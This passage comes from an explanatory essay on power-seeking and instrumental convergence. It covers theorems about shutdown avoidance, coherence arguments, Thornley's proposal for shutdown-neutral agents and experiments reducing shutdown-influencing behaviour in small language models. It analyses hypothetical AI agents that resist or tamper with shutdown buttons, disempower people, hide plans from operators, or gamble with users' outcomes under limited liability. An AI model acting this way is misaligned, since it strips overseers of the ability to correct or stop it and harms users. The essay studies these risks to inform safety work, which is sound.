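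Both descriptions treat the outcomes symmetrically, but every easy-to-please agent takes the veto and every hard-to-please agent takes the boost. These two distributions violate Tarsney's condition that every range of utility functions has positive probability. But distributions that satisfy the condition can come arbitrarily close to these two, so either choice can still be almost certain. Ranking the veto either above or below the boost therefore fails for one of the two kinds of agent.

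Even if we don't know which outcomes an agent prefers, we may need to know how its preferences are structured. An agent that mostly wants to avoid one disaster would find different powers useful than an agent with one ambitious goal.

### When near-absolute power is available

The difficulty disappears when one option gives the agent absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An easy-to-please agent can use absolute power to avoid its one bad outcome, and a hard-to-please agent can use it to get its one good outcome. No expected utility maximizer can do better from any other position. Nobody is likely to have absolute power in practice, but expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries, so near-absolute power is almost as attractive.

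If an agent's best outcome has a utility of 1 and its worst has a utility of 0, a position from which it could bring about any outcome with 99% probability is worth at least 0.99. If a failed attempt to reach this position leads to the worst outcome, an agent that expects a utility of 0.5 without trying should try when its chance of success is above about 51%. The threshold is about 5% for an agent that expects only 0.05, and about 91% for one that expects 0.9.

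We can therefore better predict what AI systems will do if we expect them to have a good chance at near-absolute power, unless they already expect to do well without it or would have to give up a lot to seek it. Tarsney contrasts this with a world like ours, where many agents hold each other in check. There, even the most powerful agents can't hope for near-absolute power, and pursuing power may mean giving up things an agent wants, such as a quiet private life. Knowing that power is useful for many goals might then not help us much in predicting what an AI will do.

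### From avoiding shutdown to disempowering people

Thorstad's first objection to Turner and colleagues' theorems is that they most directly concern avoiding shutdown, not the catastrophic degree of power-seeking that the case for existential risk needs. If an AI were already trying to disempower us, a tendency to resist shutdown would explain why switching it off might not work. But that tendency isn't a reason to think the AI would try to disempower us in the first place.

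Thorstad considers two arguments for Turner and colleagues' conjecture about accumulating resources at other agents' expense. The first argument is that an agent that wants to keep its options open will take resources so that people can't use them to close off those options. Following Gallow, he replies that disempowering people might itself close off options, and that an agent could value its options without causing a catastrophe to keep them. The second is that agents seek power in Turner and colleagues' sense, meaning a better position from which to achieve their goals. But an agent can want a better position in order to save the whales or help humanity.

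The best reply comes from Tarsney's discussion of when one agent's power reduces another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each go along with anybody else's suggestion. Each has absolute power over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. But if they want different toppings and won't give way, one of them can be sure of getting mushrooms only if the others can't prevent it. Similarly, if an AI and humanity want incompatible things, the AI can have near-absolute power only if people can't stop it.

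This fills the gap only for AIs that can get near-absolute power, want it enough to accept the risks, and have goals that conflict with ours. Tarsney does not settle when disempowering others would be a convergent instrumental goal.

### Dreamland

Thorstad next adds Dreamland, a large network of states, to Turner and colleagues' building. The robot can also enter Dreamland from the fork. Once inside, it can move freely between states but can never leave Dreamland. Each state stands for some harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

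If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the robot can do in either wing. Turner and colleagues' theorem then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for at least as many reward functions in every orbit as entering either wing. For example, suppose Dreamland has 100 states. Among the functions that reward only one state, entering Dreamland is best in the long run for 100, entering one of the wings for four, and switching off for one.

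Thorstad thinks that a defender of the theorems has two options, both bad. If most agents really would enter Dreamland, the threat is easy to remove, because we can teach AI systems about Dreamland and they will go there. If sophisticated agents would instead see that all the states in Dreamland are much alike and value them similarly, then counting states is a poor guide to behavior, and we can't infer much from the fact that shutdown is only one state.

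A defender could reply that Thorstad's Dreamland is available only at the fork, whereas in practice an AI system that could count sheep forever could usually start tomorrow instead of today. While it stays outside, it has all of Dreamland's options as well as its own, so a patient agent gains nothing by entering now. This reply uses the plain inclusion of options in the first row of Tarsney's table, so it needs no relabeling. A real Dreamland would also run on hardware that people could unplug, so an agent that wanted to stay there forever might want control of the hardware first.

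The reply fails if Dreamland is a one-time offer. The defender then has to say whether counting 41 sheep and counting 42 sheep are different outcomes in the sense that matters. If they aren't, the argument about survival can still hold in Tarsney's version. An agent can't choose among the outcomes that might follow its destruction, so it has only one lottery over them, however finely we divide them. But the size of the majority that avoids shutdown depends on how many different outcomes we count among those the agent could choose if it avoids shutdown.

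### An agent acts on its own goals

Thorstad also objects that facts about permuted goals are "motivationally inert". A robot that values being off at 3, the workshop and stairwell at 2, and the library and lounge at 1 will switch itself off. It would go to the library if we swapped the values of "off" and the library, but it acts on the values it has.

Perhaps the concern is that the robot could easily have ended up with different values, so that most robots trained like it would avoid shutdown. Thorstad doubts this for agents that can learn values in a reasonably well-chosen, if imperfect, training environment. He compares it to his own choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. He doesn't think he could easily have had these values the other way around. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 doesn't make him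 more likely to have become a criminal, even though some crime comes out best in 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values.

The strongest answer is that Tarsney uses a symmetric distribution to represent an observer's ignorance of the agent's goals, so the permutations aren't meant to describe the agent's psychology. The robot that wants to be off isn't a counterexample, because an observer who knew what it wanted would predict that it would switch off and wouldn't need the distribution.

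Tarsney's answer works for somebody who knows nothing about the agent's goals. But we do know something about Thorstad and old ladies, which is why the count of 18 out of 24 seems so irrelevant. The objection is therefore strongest against anyone who has evidence about an agent's goals but uses the count as if they had none.

### Ignorance or forecast?

The symmetric distribution can express ignorance, in which case the results describe what to expect if we know nothing about an agent's goals that would distinguish one outcome from another. It can also be a forecast that the process producing AI systems is about as likely to give them one arrangement of values as another.

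The ignorance reading is easier to defend, but it settles less than it seems to. We can treat outcomes symmetrically only once we have listed them, and ignorance about goals doesn't determine the list. If a robot can shut down or stay on for a cherry or an apple, shutting down is its favorite outcome with probability 1/3, but if we count "fruit" as a single outcome, the probability is 1/2. Dreamland relies on the same freedom to choose the list, on a larger scale. Even with a fixed list, the probability that the agent choosing between a veto and a boost takes the veto can be close to 0 or close to 1.

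Treating the distribution as a forecast requires a strong claim about how developers and training produce goals. Gallow grants for the sake of argument that, without careful planning, we should think of an AI's desires as a random sample, but he thinks it is fair to worry that an AI trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task than any of the countless alternatives. Thorstad objects that we want to know what will happen given the choices human designers will make, not what would happen if they used no judgment. Tarsney doesn't offer the forecast, and he says he hasn't argued that the goals of real AI systems will be anything close to random.

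One way to connect the two readings is to start with the count and adjust it for what we know. Suppose an agent could settle in 100 places, one of them "off", and shutting down is optimal for one reward function in every hundred. The odds are then 99 to 1 against the agent wanting to shut down. If development is 1,000 times as likely to produce any given function that favors shutdown as any given function that doesn't, the odds become 1,000 to 99 in favor, a probability of about 91%. If only one function in a million favored shutdown, the same adjustment would give a probability of about 0.1%.

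Much of the dispute is about the size of this adjustment. Thorstad thinks it is large, because a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. As some evidence that AI systems wouldn't pursue a badly specified goal regardless of the harm, he asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds. The model could recognize the problem, but an answer to a hypothetical question in a chat is weak evidence about what a more capable system would do when acting on its own.

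Tarsney describes an argument for worry that doesn't assume goals are random. If power is useful for most goals, if intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and if it is hard to check what an agent wants before deployment, then we shouldn't be extremely confident that a new agent won't seek power. For a catastrophic risk, even a 50% chance would be more than enough to worry about. But he isn't sure how much weight to give this argument, because it is unclear whether such tendencies will be hard to remove reliably.

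An AI might also have an intrinsic aversion to seeking power. Tarsney points out that if we don't know an agent's basic preferences, such an aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power, so random agents might still choose power more often than not. But if developers have trained an aversion into an AI, the two are no longer equally likely, and our prediction should depend on how well the training worked.

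## Whether the two arguments support each other

The coherence argument gives a reason to expect the optimizers that the optimal-policy argument assumes, so it is natural to join the two:

1. Sufficiently capable agents avoid sure losses, and so act as if they maximize expected utility for some utility function.
2. Most utility functions make it optimal to keep options open.
3. So sufficiently capable agents will probably keep their options open.

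Step 2 replaces the observation in C4 with a theorem. But even if we grant both steps, the conclusion follows only if "utility function" means the same thing in each. In step 1, a utility function ranks whatever the agent has preferences about, whereas in step 2 it ranks states or final outcomes.

### Relabeling a preference ordering

Turner examines the link between the two arguments in a post about agents that satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. He starts from an agent's preferences over lotteries and relabels the outcomes, just as the theorems swap values in a utility function.

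If the robot that can shut down or stay on for A or B has utilities of 10 for shutting down, 5 for A and 0 for B, it is indifferent between A for certain and a coin flip between shutting down and B. If we swap shutting down and A in its preferences, we get a robot that likes A best and is indifferent between shutting down for certain and a coin flip between A and B. The new preferences satisfy the axioms if the old ones did, because none of the axioms refers to a particular outcome.

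The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem implies that each of these orderings has a utility function, which is unique except for the choice of zero and unit (as with Celsius and Fahrenheit). The relabeled robot's utility function swaps two of the old values, assigning 5 to shutting down, 10 to A and 0 to B. So the six relabelings match the six ways of assigning the utilities. Since changing the zero or unit never changes which option is best, the four-in-six majority for staying on is the same whether we count orderings or utility functions. Turner proved that this holds for any finite set of outcomes.

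He concludes that, where the power-seeking theorems apply, an agent's coherence is evidence that it prefers to stay on and keep its options open. The strength of this evidence depends on what an incoherent agent would do. If an incoherent robot would flip a coin to decide whether to shut down, learning that the robot is coherent, with preferences drawn at random from the orbit, raises the probability that it stays on from 1/2 to 2/3. But if an incoherent robot would pick one of the three final outcomes at random, it would also stay on with probability 2/3, so learning that the robot is coherent would not change the probability of shutdown.

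### Counting histories

The equivalence carries over whatever share the theorems establish, even if it is only half. Turner points out that the share is half when utility functions rank whole histories of actions and observations.

Suppose the robot chooses action x or y at each of two steps. At the first step, x shuts it down and y keeps it on. At the second step, a robot that is still on gets A with x and B with y. A robot that is off can't affect anything, but the model still has it take action x or y, and the history includes that action.

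| First action | Second action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| x | x | off |
| x | y | off |
| y | x | A |
| y | y | B |

There are 4! = 24 ways to rank the four histories, and each history comes first in six of them. Two of the histories involve staying on, so staying on is best in 12 rankings and shutting down is best in the other 12.

Adding steps doesn't break the tie. In a ten-step version, each first action leads to 2⁹ = 512 histories as long as the environment is deterministic. If we know only that an agent has coherent preferences over such histories, we can't predict anything about its behavior. Shah made the same point with a single utility function in the example of the twitching robot.

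The tie depends on the idle actions. If the record stopped at shutdown, there would be one history with shutdown and two without, and staying on would again be best in four rankings out of six. In the ten-step version, it would be best in 512 out of every 513. So a choice about how to record histories, which has no effect on the robot or its surroundings, can move the share of rankings in which staying on is best from 50% to 99.8%. Even then, the robot would tend only to stay on, not to gather resources, because once it has stayed on, every further action leads to equally many histories.

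### The dispute over an action log

A commenter on Turner's work thought this result counted against the theorems. A device that logs every action the agent takes but affects nothing else can be added to any environment. Two different sequences of actions then never lead to the same state, so the possible paths form a tree that branches equally everywhere. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, every state has the same POWER. The commenter argued that it makes no sense for adding a log to abolish instrumental convergence.

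Turner accepted that convergence disappears for goals over the logged states, but he distinguished two ways of choosing rewards for the same robot with the same options. If we draw rewards for the original states and ignore the log, every reward function treats "off, with log xx" and "off, with log xy" alike, and staying on is optimal as often as it was without the log. If we instead draw a new reward for each combination of state and log, most goals depend partly on the log, and the tendency to stay on disappears.

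The commenter replied that ordinary environments already contain logs, such as security camera video. Turner answered that the imagined log keeps recording a robot's choices even after the robot has been blown up, which a camera can't do. The commenter then suggested a robot that is sealed in a box and can still move but can't influence anything outside. The commenter also noted that in any deterministic, time-reversible environment, the present state determines which actions the agent took, except where two actions have identical effects.

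They also disagreed about a chatbot whose messages appear in a detailed model of the Earth. The commenter imagined rewarding the chatbot for customers' payments and argued that an optimal chatbot would write whatever message led to control of the world's computers, if such a message existed. Turner replied that nothing in this model can expand or restrict the chatbot's ability to produce text, so most reward functions don't favor one message over another.

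I think both are right, because they concern different sets of goals. Control of the world's computers would help an AI collect payments. But a reward function drawn at random over complete descriptions of the Earth will almost never be about payments, or anything else a person would recognize as a goal.

The commenter proposed weighting reward functions by how likely we are to meet an AI that pursues them, with more weight on functions with short descriptions. Turner agreed that we could use such a distribution to calculate POWER, but he doubted that simplicity alone would restore convergence. "Always choose x" is also a simple goal, and it is entirely about the log. He still expected instrumental convergence in practice, because the goals people want to give AI systems have a lot of structure. That seems plausible, but it is a prediction about developers and training that neither argument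 proves.

### What the combined argument still needs

Shah similarly objected to the inference from "a superintelligent AI will satisfy the axioms" to "it will pursue convergent instrumental goals". When someone answered that coherence is sometimes enough, depending on what the agent is coherent over, he replied that this is an assumption and not obviously true.

Even after specifying the outcome domain, we need a probability distribution over goals. Every ordering in an orbit satisfies the coherence axioms equally well, so the axioms don't determine which one an AI is likely to have. We also need to specify a time horizon, because a coherent agent may care only about its next move, while the theorem about avoiding shutdown in the long run assumes a patient agent.

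Tarsney's model avoids the mismatch over domains because his agents maximize expected utility over final outcomes. He doesn't derive this, but calls it "undeniably a substantive assumption" and adopts it as the standard account of instrumental rationality in AI safety research. In a footnote he mentions a possible justification, that optimization would penalize sure losses and so eliminate agents that don't maximize expected utility. He is skeptical of it and refers the reader to Thornley and Bales. Thorstad notes that many arguments that infer what an agent will pursue from what would help it rely on a model like this, but he sets that objection aside.

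### Does the coherence argument assume that agents want resources?

Instrumental convergence might also support coherence arguments. Under C1, losing a dollar counts as a loss, but that is true only for an agent that wants dollars. Wentworth acknowledges that coherence theorems implicitly assume that a system wants more resources "(instrumentally, not necessarily as an end goal)". We then infer its other preferences, he writes, from what it will spend resources on. He thinks resources are a sensible measuring stick "to the extent that we buy instrumental convergence".

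If an agent wants money, C1 to C3 are supposed to show that its preferences among other things, such as pizza toppings, fit a utility function. C3 is not an argument that agents want resources. Omohundro argued for C4 separately, based on what most goals require. The reasoning would be circular only if we assumed that agents want resources, inferred that they have utility functions, and then cited the utility functions as our only evidence that they want resources.

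Justifying the measure with Tarsney's result about positions that improve every available lottery is circular in a less obvious way. His proof assumes expected utility maximization, which the coherence argument is meant to establish. But the result needs only the weaker assumption that the agent prefers to shift probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more.

The assumption limits the argument's scope, even though it seems harmless, because payments don't show that an agent is inconsistent if it wants to own as little as possible. Wentworth answers that we mostly care about systems that steer the world toward particular outcomes, and that a system that throws away money or energy probably won't steer very well. He describes this argument as intuitive, not mathematical.

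### Resources as the link between decisions

Turner hoped for a closer connection between the two arguments. He thought that goal-directed behavior arises more naturally from coherence over resources than from coherence over histories, and that a theorem might show why. He started from Wentworth's observation about real-time strategy games, in which players gather materials to build units and buildings. Over a long game, players can build, destroy or move almost anything, so the distant future depends mostly on a few resource counts. Agents that want to control distant things will therefore compete for the same few resources nearby.

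Wentworth suggested a way to define resources without first deciding that money or energy is one. An agent makes decisions in several settings that hardly affect each other, and whatever small amount of information links the settings is the resource. For example, suppose a robot plays chess in the morning and in the afternoon, and only its battery charge carries over. In the morning it uses four units of charge on an extra game. In the afternoon it turns down an extra game that would use one unit. It could have skipped the first game, played the second, and had the same number of games with three units left over.

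If the robot cares only about the number of games and the charge left over, it can avoid this waste by trading charge for games at the same rate in both settings. That rate acts like part of a utility function. In this environment, the robot also has a reason to save charge, because more charge leaves it more choices in the afternoon. Coherence and instrumental convergence would then both come from the way the environment connects one decision to another.

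Turner said this seemed on track, but it was a sketch and not a theorem. He also warned that what counts as a resource depends on the situation, since money is useless to someone alone in Alpha Centauri. A successful theorem might explain why agents that care about distant things use resources consistently, but we would still need some other reason to expect AI systems to care about them.

### Agents with no preference about when they shut down

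If an agent had to care about its own survival to avoid sure losses, the coherence argument would support part of the case for power-seeking without counting how many goals favor it. Thornley's proposal for agents that allow shutdown is a good test of whether avoiding sure losses does require this.

An agent with complete preferences is neutral about shutdown only when it values a short life and a long life exactly equally, which is rare. Suppose it is indifferent between a short life in which it makes 10 paperclips and a long life in which it makes 12. If the long life offers 13 instead, the agent prefers it and may resist shutdown. If the short life offers 11 instead, the agent prefers that and may try to cause shutdown.

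*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a possible life of the agent, and two trajectories have the same length if shutdown comes after the same number of steps. A POST-agent can prefer more paperclips to fewer among lives of the same length, but it has no preference between lives of different lengths, however many paperclips each contains. Thornley defines preference by behavior, so the agent chooses at random when it has no preference.

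This doesn't mean that it would resist shutdown half the time. Thornley argues that a competent agent never treats any length of life as impossible, so it always chooses between lotteries that give every length some probability. He compares its situation to a free ice cream whose flavor depends on the spin of a wheel. If you have no preference between the flavors, you won't pay the server a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, a POST-agent won't pay to make a long life more likely, a condition he calls Neutrality. In his main example, resisting shutdown costs one paperclip:

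| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 90% chance, 1 paperclip | 10% chance, 3 paperclips | 1.2 |
| Resist | 10% chance, 0 paperclips | 90% chance, 2 paperclips | 1.8 |

An agent that maximizes expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for early and late shutdown. It allows shutdown because doing so yields 1 paperclip instead of 0 if shutdown comes early, and 3 instead of 2 if it comes late.

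Neutrality doesn't settle cases where each option is better for some length. With a few more conditions, Thornley derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+. Under this rule, the agent adds up the utilities for the different lengths and ignores how its choice affects their probabilities. Suppose an agent can earn $1 now, or invest and earn $3 later if it is still running. Taking the $1 gives 1 + 1 = 2 and investing gives 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent invests.

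An agent that follows this rule behaves like an expected utility maximizer that is certain it can't affect when it shuts down. Its preferences are complete over the lotteries it will face, though incomplete across lives of different lengths. If Thornley is right, an agent can therefore be consistent in everything it does and still place no value on survival.

### Would such an agent stay neutral?

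*Why Not Subagents?* predicts that agents with incomplete preferences will tend to fill the gaps, and Thornley again replies that an agent that sticks to its plans has no need to. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, offers theorems in support of this reply and rejects the claim that agents with incomplete preferences must play dominated strategies. The paper also explains that the gaps matter because an agent with complete preferences would strictly prefer some shutdown times to others, and so would have a reason to tamper with the shutdown button.

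One critic worried that an agent following Petersen's rule would pick a plan when someone turned it on and then act as if its preferences were complete. It might prevent anyone from pressing the button and stop its operators from interfering. Petersen replied that the rule permits either outcome but requires neither, so the agent has no reason to shift probability between them. This answers the worry about the agent's reasons at the start, but the critic was more concerned with what it would do once it was carrying out a plan.

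Another difficulty is that a neutral agent may want to live longer only when things are going well. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent will have $5 if it gets good news and avoids early shutdown, and $2 otherwise. Before the news arrives, it can build a robot that will resist shutdown for it if the news is good. With the robot, good news accounts for a larger share of the agent's possible long lives, so its expected money in a long life rises from $2.50 to about $3.33. Building the robot doesn't change the $2 it would have in a short life, so the agent builds it.

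Thornley thinks this will rarely matter, because such commitments have a cost. If the robot costs $1, the agent gets $1 instead of $2 in a short life and about $2.33 instead of $2.50 in a long one, so it doesn't build the robot. But a cheap enough robot would still be worth building, so POST alone doesn't guarantee that the agent will never arrange to resist shutdown.

### What neutrality costs

Neutral agents can also be reckless. Suppose an agent can steal $2 or earn $1, and will make another $100 if it isn't shut down early. Stealing raises the chance of early shutdown from 10% to 90%. The agent steals, because it gets $2 instead of $1 if it is shut down early and $102 instead of $101 if it isn't. Yet stealing yields $12 on average, while working yields $91. This isn't a loss by the agent's own preferences, but its owner would consider it one. Thornley accepts that this is a drawback,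 and replies that people could shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid stealing.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the loss in performance is large. In his example, a game on a small grid lasts two steps, but the agent can press a button to extend it to five and collect more coins. An ordinary agent learns to press the button, while a POST-agent chooses at random between the short and long games, even if the long one offers a thousand times as many coins. Thornley would say that agents in the real world choose between lotteries that include every length, so they wouldn't choose at random. But a neutral agent still wouldn't give up even one coin to make the long game more likely, so in some cases it would lose just as much.

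Thorstad also questions whether agents need incomplete preferences to accept shutdown. Thornley's earlier theorem that agents tend to manipulate their shutdown buttons assumes that they care only about what happens afterwards, not about what they did to the button. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than drop it, but drops it when told to. An AI that cared about human wishes could likewise prefer to stay on when nobody objects and to shut down when somebody asks. Its preferences could be complete over histories that include the request. Thornley answers that it is hard to reliably train an AI to be averse to resisting shutdown, because what counts as resisting depends on complicated human preferences. For example, an AI that avoids shutdown by manipulating its users is resisting, but one that avoids it by satisfying them isn't.

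POST may be easier to train because it is simpler. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tests a reward function that penalizes agents for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length. In new test environments, the trained agents collected 11% or 18% more of the available reward for each length than ordinary agents, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, then let them pay to influence when shutdown would occur. Training cut the average probability of paying by about half. Qwen's fell from 0.62 to 0.30, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23. This is a large reduction, but a fully neutral agent would never pay.

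Even full neutrality would not prevent other kinds of power-seeking. A POST-agent can still invest, gather resources and protect itself from damage, because these can help it within a life of a given length. One reader imagined an agent that wants to build a paperclip factory where somebody lives. It might send a drone to kill that person, and hide the plan so that nobody could shoot the drone down. Thornley replied that hiding the plan would help only if people would otherwise fight the drone without shutting down the agent, which he thinks is unlikely. His reply assumes that people would notice the drone and shut down the agent in time.

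## Short horizons and myopic agents

A POST-agent doesn't try to lengthen its life, but it still plans ahead within a life of any given length. A more direct way to weaken the incentives to seek power is to build an agent that doesn't look far ahead. Researchers call such agents myopic, but they use the word in at least three senses, and power-seeking differs under each.

### What "myopic" can mean

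An agent can be myopic because it discounts heavily (low γ). This shrinks the value of distant rewards but doesn't reduce it to zero. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1,000,000 that arrives in 100 steps is worth about 27 now, so the agent would give up an immediate reward of 20 for it. How myopic the agent is also depends on how long a step lasts. At γ = 0.99, a reward loses half its value every 69 steps, which is about a minute if each step takes a second and about ten weeks if each step takes a day.

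An agent can also be myopic because it cares only about reward within one episode, which is one run of a task from a starting state to a reset. A chess robot that cares only about its current game gains nothing from what happens afterward. But it might still lock the fuse box if it expected someone to cut the power at move 20. If an episode lasts a year, the agent has plenty of time to benefit from money and influence.

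In the strictest sense, a myopic agent has preferences only about its immediate output, not about anything the output causes. An example is a chess program whose only goal is for its next move to be the one a grandmaster would play. It has no preference about whether it wins or gets another move. Its moves will still protect its king, because grandmasters' moves do.

### Varying the discount rate

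The optimal-policy theorems directly address only discounting. If γ were exactly 0, even the next state's reward would not count, so Turner and colleagues define the optimal policies at γ = 0 as those that are optimal for γ very close to 0. Such a policy moves to whichever next state has the highest reward and ignores later rewards, except perhaps to break ties.

This changes the count for the robot that can shut down now or stay on and then choose A or B. When only the final outcomes mattered, staying on was best in four of six rankings. To apply discounting, we also have to give a reward to the waiting state, in which the robot is on but hasn't yet chosen. At γ = 0 the robot compares only "off" with "waiting", so staying on is best in one of the two possible rankings. The later choice between A and B no longer gives it a reason to stay on.

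We can also work out what happens in between. Suppose that the rewards of all four states are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and that the robot remains forever in "off", A or B once it gets there. Staying on is optimal when

(1 − γ) · R(waiting) + γ · max(R(A), R(B)) > R(off)

Since R(off) is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the probability of this is just the average of the left-hand side:

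(1 − γ) · 1/2 + γ · 2/3 = 1/2 + γ/6

So the probability is 50% at γ = 0, about 58% at γ = 0.5, and 65% at γ = 0.9, and it approaches two-thirds as γ approaches 1. If the robot could choose among 99 final states instead of two, the probability would still be 50% at γ = 0, but it would be about 75% at γ = 0.5 and would approach 99% as γ approaches 1. The overwhelming majorities in favor of staying on therefore depend on patience as well as the number of options.

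POWER, the measure of how well an agent can do on average over many reward functions, also depends on γ. In the building with two wings, the workshop's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which falls from about 0.67 when γ is near 0 to 0.61 when γ is 0.5 and 0.58 when γ is near 1. The library's POWER stays at 2/3, and the POWER of "off" stays at 1/2.

At the shortest horizon, the workshop and the library give the robot equal power, because from either room it can choose between two rooms for its next step. Over a longer horizon, the workshop gives it less power than the library because the robot can't stay in the stairwell. A longer horizon therefore gives more weight to choices that last, but it doesn't make every state that offers a choice more powerful.

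POWER is also a poor guide to what a very short-sighted robot will do. At the fork, the robot with γ near 0 goes to the door with the higher reward. A door's POWER depends on the rooms behind it, which are two steps from the fork. So the right door can have more POWER than the left for most reward functions without the robot being more likely to choose it.

Turner and colleagues' claims cover different discount rates:

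| Discount rate | Claim |
|---|---|
| Every γ from 0 to 1 | If one state's options contain a copy of another's, it has at least as much POWER for most distributions over reward functions. Under stricter conditions, an action that keeps more options open is at least as likely to be optimal. |
| Strictly between 0 and 1 | If there is also an extra option that matters, the reverse claims are false. |
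| γ = 1, as average reward | Optimal policies tend to end up in larger sets of long-run patterns and to avoid shutdown. |
| Close enough to 1 | An action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 still does so. |
| Near 1, conjectured | Optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. |

The claims in the first row can hold because of a tie. At γ = 0, for example, going left and going right at the fork are optimal for equally many reward functions in every orbit.

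The general result about shutdown is in the table's row for average reward. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that Turner and colleagues' argument about shutdown rests on a corollary that assumes no discounting, which he leaves out to keep the mathematics manageable. This detail matters to anyone applying the argument to a system that discounts.

A later theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which Thorstad discusses, allows discounting. Suppose shutting down is optimal for some reward function. If we swap the reward for being off with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to, shutting down is no longer optimal, provided the discount factor γ is high enough.

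How high γ must be depends on how far away the other state is. Suppose that after the swap the other state is worth twice as much per step as being off, but reaching it takes ten steps longer than shutting down, with no reward on the way. Staying on is then better only if γ¹⁰ is more than 1/2, which means γ must be above about 0.93. If reaching it takes 100 steps longer, γ must be above about 0.993.

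### Coherence without foresight

The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't mention time, so an agent can satisfy all four while placing no value on anything after tonight.

A short-sighted agent can even lose money regularly without being incoherent. Imagine a robot that runs an ice cream stall and has a γ of 1/4 per day. Every evening a trader offers it $10 for its freezer, and every morning he offers to sell the freezer back for $30. The robot accepts the evening offer because, to it, paying $30 tomorrow is only as bad as paying $7.50 today. In the morning it buys the freezer back because it needs the freezer to sell $100 worth of ice cream that day. After 30 rounds the robot has lost $600 to the trader.

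The robot maximizes the same discounted sum of money throughout, even though this looks like a money pump. Judging by what it cared about the night before a sale, it never wishes it had kept the freezer that night. The $600 is a loss only if we weight all the days equally, which the robot doesn't do, so showing it the total would give it no reason to change.

The stall's owner does have a reason to make the robot more patient, since any robot with a γ above 1/3 would refuse the evening offer. Pressure from owners and competitors can therefore lengthen an agent's horizon, but this gives the agent a new preference about time rather than removing an inconsistency. The coherence argument gives no reason to expect this change unless we add a claim about what people want from AI.

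### What patience adds to the shutdown problem

Thornley (2024), in *The Shutdown Problem*, proves that the more patient an agent is, the more it will give up to influence whether someone presses its shutdown button. This result doesn't require counting reward functions or assuming that the agent maximizes expected utility.

It requires the agent's preferences to be complete and transitive, and the preference between two options can't depend on what else is on offer. The agent must also be indifferent between two lives if it achieves its goals equally well at every step in both and the button is pressed at the same step. Finally, the agent must be at least minimally patient, meaning it will sometimes accept less at an earlier step to get more at a later one.

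Thornley's example is an agent that wants to discover facts. Suppose it would rather find no facts now and 101 at the next step than 50 now and none at the next step, and doesn't care whether it shuts down right after finding the 50 or spends one more step finding nothing. Then it also prefers the first option to finding 50 now and shutting down. If it can use the present step to prevent the shutdown, it will give up 50 facts to do so.

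An agent can also prefer shutdown to continuing, for example if it expects continuing to go badly for its goals. The same reasoning then implies that it will give something up now to cause the shutdown. So the theorem shows that a patient agent will sometimes give something up to influence the button, but not that it will usually do so to stay on.

The amount an agent would give up to avoid shutdown grows quickly as its discount factor, γ, approaches 1. Suppose the agent will find 100 facts at every later step if it stays on and none if it doesn't. It should then be willing to give up as many as 100γ/(1 − γ) facts now to prevent a permanent shutdown. That is 100 facts if γ is 0.5, 900 if γ is 0.9, and 9,900 if γ is 0.99. If disabling the button takes time and computation that could have found 500 facts, the agent leaves it alone as long as γ is below about 0.83.

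This suggests keeping agents impatient, and Thornley considers giving them less reward for facts they discover later. He finds the approach promising, but points out that an agent that won't wait for a larger reward is also less useful. For a given level of patience, success depends on whether people can make tampering require a bigger sacrifice than the agent would accept. This seems manageable for a simple physical button, but much harder to guarantee if the agent can also hide its behavior, mislead its operators or get other agents to help.

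### Gambling near the end

A short horizon can also create risks. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, study an agent whose budget rises and falls with its rewards. The agent maximizes its total expected reward over a fixed number of rounds, but must stop if the budget reaches zero. It can't lose more than its budget, so somebody else bears any further loss.

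In their main example, an AI assistant's budget is a user's patience. A satisfied user adds 10 to the budget and a neutral one adds 1, while a dissatisfied user subtracts 20 and a very dissatisfied one subtracts 100. The assistant has three possible replies:

| Reply | Possible results | Expected reward, full losses | Expected reward, last round, budget of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | +1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
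| Moderate answer | 90% chance of +10, 10% chance of −20 | 7 | 8 |
| Extremely detailed answer | 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best if the assistant bears its losses in full. But with a budget of 10, it can lose at most 10, whether the result is −20 or −100. In the last round, it therefore chooses the extremely detailed answer, which goes wrong less often than the moderate one but is much worse for the user when it does.

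Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Near the end of the horizon, an agent with a small enough budget chooses the action with the best expected gains and ignores how bad its losses could be. If the budget is large enough, the agent maximizes expected reward, counting its losses in full. A short horizon is therefore dangerous in this way only when combined with limited liability.

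A long horizon changes the behavior of the agent with a small budget. In the last round, the assistant loses nothing by taking a 5% chance of ending the conversation. With 200 rounds left, each worth about 7 on average, the same chance means an expected loss of about 70. The assistant then asks for more detail and builds up the user's patience slowly instead of choosing the risky reply. In the calculated policies, this change happens somewhere between a horizon of 100 rounds and one of 200.

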